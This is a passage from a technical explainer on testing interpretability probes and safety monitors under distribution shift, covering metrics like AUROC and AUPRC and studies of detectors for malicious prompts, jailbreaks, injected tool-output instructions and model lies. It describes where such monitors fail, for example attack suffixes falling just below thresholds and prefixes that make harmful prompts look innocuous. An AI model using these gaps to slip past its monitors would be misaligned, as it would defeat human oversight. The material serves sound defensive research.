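# Evaluating interpretability methods under distribution shift and with aggregate benchmark scores

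## What interpretability methods claim and what it means to test them on new data

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internals as well as its outputs to work out what it has learned and why it behaves as it does. Their methods yield claims about a model, such as that a certain layer carries information about the user's intent, or that a few components account for most of the model's performance on some task. Researchers usually check such a claim on examples similar to those they used to develop it, then summarize the result as a single number, often an average over many tasks. A claim that passes this check can still fail on text from a different source. Evaluation under distribution shift means testing the claim on such text.

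Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations, and all the methods below use them.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, leaving the model itself untouched. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for example, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, a technique Google has since deployed in its Gemini models. The simplest version is the linear probe, which goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*:

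ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The function g turns the weighted sum into a prediction; for a yes-or-no property it is usually the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each token in a prompt has its own h, so the researcher must also decide which to use or how to combine them. Common choices are to use the last token of the user's message or to average w · h over all tokens. To turn the score into an alarm, the operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it.

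Alain and Bengio, who compared probes to thermometers, were asking whether a given part of the model contains any information about a given factor. High accuracy is evidence that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The probe may also have found only a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Researchers often conclude more than this from a good score. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Klindt (2026) describes the standard practice for vision models as training a linear probe and declaring a factor "represented" if accuracy is high. He proposes extra checks, including whether the probe still works out of distribution.

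A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. One unit of that dictionary is a latent, though many papers say "feature". In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, latent i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

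where x is the (rescaled) activation vector, eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ, with a learned direction dᵢ for each latent and a learned constant vector c. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, that pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

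One of those latents responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tried to show that when such a latent is active, the concept is reliably present in the text, and that changing its activation changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well passages fitted the proposed description. The bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text, so this was an informal out-of-distribution test. However, the team had picked this latent and three others because they were straightforward to interpret, so the results for these four are weak evidence about the millions of others.

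A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular task. In the classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between token positions.

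The claim is causal. If the circuit performs the task, the rest of the model should be dispensable for it. Researchers test this by ablation, replacing an internal signal and observing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the signal's average over a set of prompts, or its value on a different prompt (resampling). Replacing signals with zero gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's usual average. The team therefore used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about who should receive the drink and kept most of the rest. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it keeps under such a replacement.

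Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that circuit studies define a task only through a dataset, and that researchers usually assume, without checking, that the model uses the same mechanism for every example in it. The Mary-and-John sentences came from 15 templates. Strictly, the evidence for the circuit covers only sentences built from those templates, and any wider claim about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects is an extrapolation.

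### What a random split tests

Researchers who train a probe divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as which layer to read or where to put the threshold. They then report the probe's score on the test set, which they should not have used in either step. Holding it back keeps memorisation from inflating the score, a real risk when a probe has thousands of weights and perhaps only a few hundred examples.

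Researchers usually make these parts by shuffling all the data and setting aside a share, say 20%, for testing. Shuffling ensures that the training and test examples are samples from the same distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Such data is called in-distribution because it comes from the same sources and the same process as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from other sources or another process.

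Let x be an input, y its label, and P(x, y) the distribution that the whole collection represents. The score on a random slice estimates the probe's average performance under P. It guarantees nothing about performance under another distribution Q, especially where Q produces inputs that are very rare under P. Kramár and colleagues therefore set thresholds on validation data and then tested on sets that all differ from the training and validation distributions. Some kinds of data, including long-context attacks and known jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), appeared only in the test sets.

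### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) between two settings. Since P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), it helps to identify which factor changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose developers train a detector of harmful requests on short prompts, and users then paste in whole documents. A request for malware is as harmful on page forty of a document as it is alone on one line, but the detector was never trained on activations from page forty. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem. Training on long inputs would have raised their training costs more than tenfold, and the existing probe designs they tried performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long.

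Prevalence is the share of positive examples, here harmful requests. When it changes, P(y) differs while P(x|y) stays the same, so harmful prompts look the same but there are more or fewer of them. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is 47% malicious. On a service where only 1% of prompts are malicious, the detector can rank prompts exactly as before, but its scores no longer correspond to the same probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt is malicious are multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A prompt that deserved a 90% probability in the benchmark deserves about 9% on the service. An operator who knows the new prevalence can make this correction with arithmetic alone.

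The relation between input and label can also change, which is known as concept shift. If the operator decides that working exploit code is now acceptable for security training, the same prompt gets a different label. No formula can correct for this, because the relationship has changed "in an unknown way" (*Shift Happens*, 2021).

These categories can overlap. If malicious-looking prompts become more common and P(y|x) stays fixed, prevalence rises too, so the same change fits two definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by counting a case as covariate shift only if P(x|y) also changes. The categories are also connected because, as the Bayes calculation above shows, changing prevalence alone alters P(y|x).

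The category also depends on how x is defined. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe making harmful prompts innocuous by putting "How many words are in the following text" in front of them. If x is the whole prompt, these are new inputs with correct labels. But for a detector that responds only to dangerous words, x is those words, and P(y|x) has changed because they no longer indicate a harmful request.

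For a probe, x is the activation vector, and the distinction affects how to interpret a failure. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did worse on data from other distributions, especially on tasks with long answers, but linear probes trained and tested within each distribution did well. The activations therefore still contained the information, though its relation to correctness appears to have changed. So a lower score under shift is, on its own, weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

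### Noise, shortcuts and signal

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise is specific to the particular training examples. A shortcut, which they call a "spurious correlation", predicts the label throughout the training sources but not elsewhere. True signal predicts the label both in those sources and elsewhere.

| What the probe has picked up | Works on training examples | Works on held-out examples from the same sources | Works on examples from new sources |
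|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | No | No |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A held-out test from the same sources corresponds to the third column, where shortcut and signal are indistinguishable, so the test exposes only noise. More data of the same kind does not help, because a shortcut is a real regularity of P and a larger sample will confirm it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

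The DeepMind team found a shortcut of this kind in its own data. To build a detector of harmful intent, it took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions and questions. Before settling on the data, the team checked which SAE latents best separated the two sets. One of the best appeared to respond to question marks. The team went back to the prompts and found that this latent separated the sets because every harmful prompt was an instruction, while Alpaca also contained questions.

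A random split would not have exposed this problem. Every prompt with a question mark in the training set is harmless, and the same is true in the held-out slice because its prompts come from the same two collections. A probe that relied on question marks would have earned a better test score, but it would then have labelled a harmful request harmless when a user phrased it as a question. Smith and colleagues also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before training the probes they reported. They presume that their linear probes would otherwise have learned these patterns, and they are unsure they would have noticed the question marks from linear probing alone.

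Other researchers have measured what happens when such patterns remain in the data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of several models to separate malicious from benign prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alpaca as the benign set and ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious one, accuracy was 99.4% on a random 20% slice of the data, but the same setup recognised only 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench as malicious. This may be partly because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so the classifier could have learned to treat questions as malicious and instructions, such as HarmBench's, as benign, the reverse of the pattern at DeepMind. The classifiers also responded to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40–80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

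Training on a broader mix of datasets narrows the gap but does not close it. Fomin pooled 18 datasets, eleven of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict the label in those eleven by recognizing the source. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, was 0.997 on held-out examples from the same sources and 0.912 on datasets excluded from its training. Only six of the datasets supplied the held-out examples, so the two figures cover different prompts, but cross-validation with random splits across all 18 datasets gave 0.996.

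Research on evaluating these methods therefore addresses whether a method's result holds on other data and whether a reader can tell from the summary score if it does.

Two metrics can disagree about how well a method holds up, even after a very mild change in the data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, 3.3 character edits on average, and re-ran a linear probe for malicious intent. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925. But at the threshold where 1% of benign prompts set off a false alarm, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means the probe missed more than five times as many. Someone who saw only the AUROC would conclude that typos hardly matter. The bundle of errors was a stress test and does not reproduce any measured pattern of user typing.

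## What the common scores measure when one class is rare

In the typo experiment, AUROC barely changed while the detection rate fell by twelve points, because the two scores summarise the same list of probe outputs differently. Scores also differ in whether they depend on the mix of positives and negatives in the test set, and probe benchmarks rarely have the same mix as real use.

### The scores and what goes into them

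At a given threshold, every example is a true positive (TP, a positive that the probe flags), a false negative (FN, a positive it misses), a false positive (FP, a negative it flags) or a true negative (TN, a negative it does not flag). All the usual scores are computed from the counts of these four outcomes, either at one threshold or across all thresholds.

| Score | Definition | Changes with prevalence? |
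|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | No |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | No |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all examples | Yes |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Yes |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Yes |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of TPR against FPR | No |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Yes |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | TPR at the threshold that a chosen share of negatives exceeds | No |

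The true positive rate depends only on the positives and the false positive rate only on the negatives. If a researcher doubles the negatives by collecting more of the same kind, FP and TN both double and the false positive rate stays the same. Any score built from these two rates alone is therefore independent of prevalence on average, as long as the distribution of examples within each class doesn't change. Precision compares true positives with false positives, so it falls as negatives become more common.

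As the threshold falls, both rates rise from 0 to 1, and plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (1982), showed that the area under this curve equals the ranking probability that defines AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores.

AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision measured at each positive in the ranked list, where precision is the share of examples ranked at or above that point that are positive. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test set but far better than chance on one with 1% positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) points to a standard image benchmark in which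 90% of the test items count as anomalies, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.90.

### One probe at three levels of prevalence

Suppose a probe flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. With prevalence π, true positive rate T and false positive rate F,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this at three levels of prevalence. The two areas depend on the whole distribution of scores, so their values are calculated by assuming that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

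| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | AUPRC | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of a detector that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, 1% of them malicious, this probe would catch 900 of the 1,000 malicious prompts and raise 4,950 false alarms. The probe is the same in every row, yet its accuracy rises slightly as it becomes less useful. When 1% of prompts are malicious, a detector that never fires would have higher accuracy than the probe.

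The formula also gives the false positive rate an operator needs. For half the alarms to be correct with T still at 90%, F has to be about 0.9% at 1% prevalence and about 0.09% at 0.1% prevalence. This is why it is useful to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. A good AUROC guarantees little about the true positive rate at those levels.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tests whether a document's likelihood under the language model OLMo 2 reveals that the document was in the training data. AUROC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false positive rate and only 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. Training on a document once had slightly shifted the likelihood of nearly all documents, by less than the typical variation between documents, and had not produced a separate group with conspicuously high scores. At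 the 1% false positive rate, precision was 79% if half the candidate documents came from the training data and 17% if one in twenty did.

### Few positives make AUROC noisy

AUROC keeps the same expected value when positives are rare, but it becomes harder to measure. Hanley and McNeil derived an approximate standard error for an area A, measured on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

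Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives.

An AUROC of 0.9 on 100 test items has a standard error of 0.03 if 50 items are positive and 0.09 if only 5 are. The usual 95% interval is about 0.84 to 0.96 in the first case. In the second, it runs from 0.72 to above 1, which is impossible for an AUROC, so the normal approximation fails there. Two probes that score 0.85 and 0.92 with only five positives among the test items may well be equally good.

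Adding more negatives hardly reduces the uncertainty. With 5 positives and 9,995 negatives, the formula still gives 0.09, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from which five positives happened to be in the test set. The same problem is easier to see in the true positive rate, which can only change in steps of 20 points when there are five positives.

Hermary and colleagues demonstrated the noise by scoring random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios, from 99:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed centred on 0.5 at every ratio, but at the extremes the runs that scored above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. A single positive placed at random in the ranking would produce exactly that average, so the cause is probably the number of positives rather than the ratio itself. F1 varied much less, typically by under 0.05, but when positives are rare a random detector's F1 is close to zero and has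 little room to vary.

### Imbalance in training, in the test set and in use

Positives can be rare in the data used to train a probe, in the data used to test it, or in the prompts it eventually monitors. These are separate problems, and saying only that "the data are imbalanced" doesn't specify which one is present.

A probe trained on few positives can end up with poor weights. Any held-out score, including AUROC, can reveal this if the test set has enough positives. Training imbalance also has a less harmful effect, which is to lower the constant b that a logistic probe learns. This lowers the probe's output for every example without changing the ranking, so AUROC and AUPRC stay the same. But the probe flags fewer examples at the default threshold of 0.5, which changes accuracy, precision and F1. Lowering the threshold corrects this.

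Rebalancing the training data can lower AUPRC and F1 while barely changing AUROC. *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from records with about 14 survivors per death. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, it tested four remedies, including discarding survivors and giving deaths more weight. AUROC was 0.940 or 0.941 every time. AUPRC fell from 0.740 without any remedy to between 0.692 and 0.708, and F1 also fell, even though the team chose a new threshold for each version. The remedies must therefore have changed the order of the patients ranked near the top for predicted risk. Without the penalty, discarding survivors lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.887 and AUPRC from 0.739 to 0.511. In interpretability, researchers have varied the training balance across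 113 probing datasets to compare SAE probes with linear ones.

When positives are scarce in the test set, sampling error grows and accuracy becomes uninformative. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* replaces accuracy in such cases with measures that include AUROC and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so a detector that never predicts a positive scores 50% at any prevalence.

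The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare positives are in use, and no score from a balanced test set shows this directly. Precision on the test set is a poor forecast of precision in use unless positives are equally common in both. It is usually better to build a test set rich in positives, measure T and F on it, and put an estimate of the real prevalence into the formula above. The test set also needs many negatives. If F is around 0.1%, a test with 1,000 negatives will produce about one false alarm, so the estimate of F, and hence of precision, could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

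### Is AUPRC better than AUROC for rare classes?

Many papers assert that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) warns that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance and describes AUPRC as more informative, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). Chen and colleagues also call AUPRC more informative.

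Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated detectors on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a detector found 500 of the positives, with 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced set. Both results are the same point on the same ROC curve, but precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, and most people would call the first result good and the second poor. They also compared two simulated detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.8, although one put far more positives among its highest scores. Only AUPRC differed between them.

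They also re-tested published tools for finding one kind of gene, on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054, while MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772. Random guessing would have had an AUPRC of 0.008.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reject the conclusion. They simulated three detectors of different quality on 10,000 examples, with one positive per 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each detector's median AUROC was the same at every ratio, so rarity does not inflate it, but AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the dependence on prevalence, because the effect of prevalence varies with the shape of the detector's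 curve. There is therefore no simple way to compare an AUPRC of 0.4 on one dataset with an AUPRC of 0.6 on another.

To evaluate the top of the ranking, they recommend a partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. In their simulations it distinguished detectors with good top ranks from those with bad ones, as AUPRC did, and it stayed constant as the class ratio changed.

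McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out exactly how the two areas differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

AUROC and AUPRC both average the false positive rate over thresholds t, one set at each positive example's score. Before averaging, AUPRC also divides each rate by the share of all examples that score above t. That share is small near the top of the list, so errors there count more.

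AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to corrections near the top of the ranking. Suppose a negative sits directly above a positive and a better probe swaps them. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, AUROC rises by 1/(n₊n₋) wherever the swap happens, but the gain in AUPRC depends on the position. If the swap moves the first positive from rank 2 to rank 1, the precision at that positive rises from 50% to 100%. If it moves the tenth positive from rank 100 to rank 99, the precision there rises from 10.0% to 10.1%. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on how rare the positives are. They favour AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and also when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening. AUPRC suits cases where only the top few candidates will be followed up, such as picking molecules for expensive laboratory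 tests.

They also warn that when a dataset mixes populations, selecting models by AUPRC favours improvements within the group with higher prevalence, because that group's positives tend to fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with groups at 5% and 1% prevalence, the higher-prevalence group gained much more under AUPRC, and in one version the ranking within the other group got worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and the effect was clearer where they differed more. The proof assumes perfectly calibrated scores for the low-prevalence group. For probes, the obvious analogue is a test set that combines a common type of attack with a rare one.

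McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that AUPRC depends on prevalence and AUROC does not. Saito and Rehmsmeier want a plot that shows how many alarms will be correct, while their critics want a number for comparing models. AUPRC serves the first purpose only if the test set has the same prevalence as real use, which probe benchmarks seldom do. Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about top ranks seems right, but a partial AUROC or the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate addresses it without depending on prevalence.

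Hermary and colleagues mapped each measure over all combinations of true positive and true negative rates, at the class ratios of actual anomaly-detection benchmarks. They did not recommend a single measure. The measures largely agreed when anomalies made up 10–28% of the data but diverged below about 6%, where F1 and AUROC agreed least. The choice of score therefore matters most when one class is rare, as it is for monitoring probes.

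The same dispute arises in interpretability over how to score descriptions of individual units, such as SAE latents. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 evaluation measures by making correct descriptions worse and checking whether the scores fell. In one test, they added random inputs to those the description supposedly applies to, doubling their number. A sound measure's score should then fall by at least 0.001. F1 and AUPRC fell by at least that much for more than 99% of the units, accuracy for 70% and AUROC for 59%.

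Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of inputs, and we use its description to predict when it fires. A perfect description has an F1 and an AUROC of 1. If the description is broadened to cover twice as many inputs, including all those on which the latent fires, half of its positive predictions are wrong and F1 falls to 0.67. AUROC falls only to 0.9995, because the false positive rate rises by just a tenth of a percentage point.

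A second test partly addresses the objections that AUROC still moved in the right direction and that the 0.001 cut-off is arbitrary. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known functions. AUPRC did better than AUROC, at 0.84 against 0.77, and plain correlation did best at 0.88. This comparison was itself scored by AUPRC, which may favour measures with the same emphasis. Still, over-broad descriptions are a common failure, and a measure that includes precision looks better for catching them. If the inputs are a fair sample, the prevalence is also the latent's real firing rate, not an accident of how someone assembled a benchmark.

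### Why a threshold does not keep its false positive rate

An operator sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of the negatives in a calibration set, say 5%, scores above it. The false positive rate in use can differ from 5% even if the data doesn't change, because the calibration set is a sample. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting when a provider has swapped one image generator for another, gives the exact spread. With 10,000 negatives and a target of 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of cases.

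A small calibration set cannot establish that a threshold has a very low false positive rate. An operator might set the threshold at the highest score among m negatives. If a share α of all negatives scored above that level, the chance of seeing none of them in a sample of m would be (1 − α)^m. As Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, m must be at least 59 for 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%. The same formula gives 299 negatives for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of his experiments, on agents that operate a website, Gao had 23 independent negatives and declined to set a threshold.

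Distribution shift adds an error that more calibration data from the old source cannot remove. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) note in *LxCIM* that any transformation that preserves the order leaves such measures unchanged, which makes them hard to match to actual decisions.

The earlier probe had a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. If malicious and harmless prompts from a new source all score half a standard deviation higher, its AUROC is still 0.98. But at the old threshold, its true positive rate rises to 96% and its false positive rate to 12.6%. If 1% of prompts are malicious, precision drops from 15% to 7%.

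Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors read the model's internals, and the fifth relies on how improbable the text is. The team set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to two collections of harmless prompts from real users. On the first, ToxicChat, the linear probe's false positive rate was between 12% and 20%, depending on the model. On the second, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. The team also calibrated one detector on 200 ToxicChat prompts, and its false positive rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more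 than their number.

The linear probe exceeded its target partly because it had trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. It gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the threshold was too low. This is the same problem as with the random split, but it affects a threshold instead of an accuracy figure. The probe's training cannot fully explain the result, because the detector based on improbable text had no such training and also exceeded its target on ToxicChat for every model.

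Gao found a similar drift in monitors that use an agent's activations to predict whether it will follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. A threshold meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

Each case in this experiment consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, about 40% of cases with ten safe attempts will have at least one. Scoring by case also complicates the paper's most striking result, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% setting. The AUROC is for single attempts and the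 detection rate is for cases, so the gap reflects this difference in units as well as the difference between ranking attempts and applying a threshold.

Recalibrating on data from the new source brings the false positive rate back down but also lowers the detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the linear probe's threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The earlier detection rates had depended on a false positive rate two to four times the stated one.

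Detectors missed most attacks of some kinds despite a high AUROC. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that append an odd-looking suffix to a request. It caught 11% of them when 5.4% of harmless prompts set off a false alarm, and all of them when 7.6% did. By the formula from McDermott and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score above an attack. The attacks were near copies of one another and had nearly the same score, so most of them fell just below the threshold that gave 5.4% false alarms.

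## Building test sets that differ from the training data

A random split draws training and test data from the same sources, so a researcher who wants to know whether a probe works on other kinds of data has to choose what should differ between the two sets. The usual options are to edit the test prompts, hold out one type of example (such as one kind of attack or lie), hold out whole datasets, or train the probe on one task and test it on another. These are ordered only roughly from mild to severe, because a heavy edit can hurt a probe's performance more than an unfamiliar dataset does.

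### Altered inputs

Editing prompts gives the researcher the most control, because any difference in the probe's output between the original and edited prompts must come from the edit. In the typo experiment, the edits left the correct label unchanged, so a good probe's output should have stayed the same. An edit can also change the correct label while preserving the wording around it.

To test their classifiers of malicious prompts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", so the correct label changed to benign. Across three models and eight pairs of training datasets, accuracy was at least 98.6% on the original prompts and between 8% and 37% on the rewritten ones, most of which the classifiers still labelled malicious.

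An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this, because the malicious and benign collections differ so much in vocabulary and phrasing that a classifier can separate them without detecting harm. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84–100% on such a test, usually above 95%.

The team then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, and the team concluded that the classifiers had learned the phrasing of instructions. The earlier drop in accuracy supports that conclusion well, but the recovery is weaker evidence. A classifier that treats any unfamiliar phrasing as benign would also classify the reworded prompts correctly, and these classifiers labeled most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as benign. Rewording the harmful originals as well would distinguish between the two explanations.

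A test set made by editing existing prompts covers only the changes the researcher thought of. Prompts from a new source usually differ in many ways at once, including some nobody has listed.

### Held-out types of attack or lie

A researcher can instead train on some types of example and test on others. This is still a fairly mild test if all the examples come from the same datasets, because the formatting and style stay the same. Fomin makes this point about TaskTracker, an earlier activation-based detector whose developers held out some types of attack but drew the training and test prompts from the same datasets.

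A test set that differs more in type from the training data can be much harder. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to detect lies from the activations of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) either asked for the truth or told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. No statement appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probes could not succeed by memorising statements.

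The same probes were then tested on three other types of lie. In the first, the model denies knowing something when a user reveals a harmful purpose. In the second, the same kind of pressure leads it to pick a different answer from the one it normally gives. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With all the data and full access to the layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the original type and 0.67 on the new ones. For changed answers under pressure, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. The average combines uneven data, since only Llama had examples of all three types.

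Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have been partly detecting the instruction to lie. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. Splitting the data by statement did not remove this shortcut, because the instruction appeared in both the training and test sets.

More training data made transfer slightly worse. The AUROC on new lie types held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, while the score on the original type kept rising. The overall drop averaged 0.015 to 0.028, depending on how many layers the probe could read, though transfer improved for two combinations of model and lie type. A researcher who chose the amount of data by validation score would still have picked the probes that transferred less well.

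*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more mixed result for linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type of data, and probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying did not transfer to those five. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28, which is well below chance, so it was still picking up something related to truth but with the wrong sign, and reversing its scores would give about 0.72.

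### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation also changes the source of the prompts. Domain generalization researchers already used this kind of test, and Fomin applied it to linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The 18 datasets in that test contain about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and benign text.

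For each prompt, Fomin recorded the activation at the last token of the user's message. Two datasets that share a system prompt counted as one, which left 17 rounds. In each round, Fomin trained a logistic-regression probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

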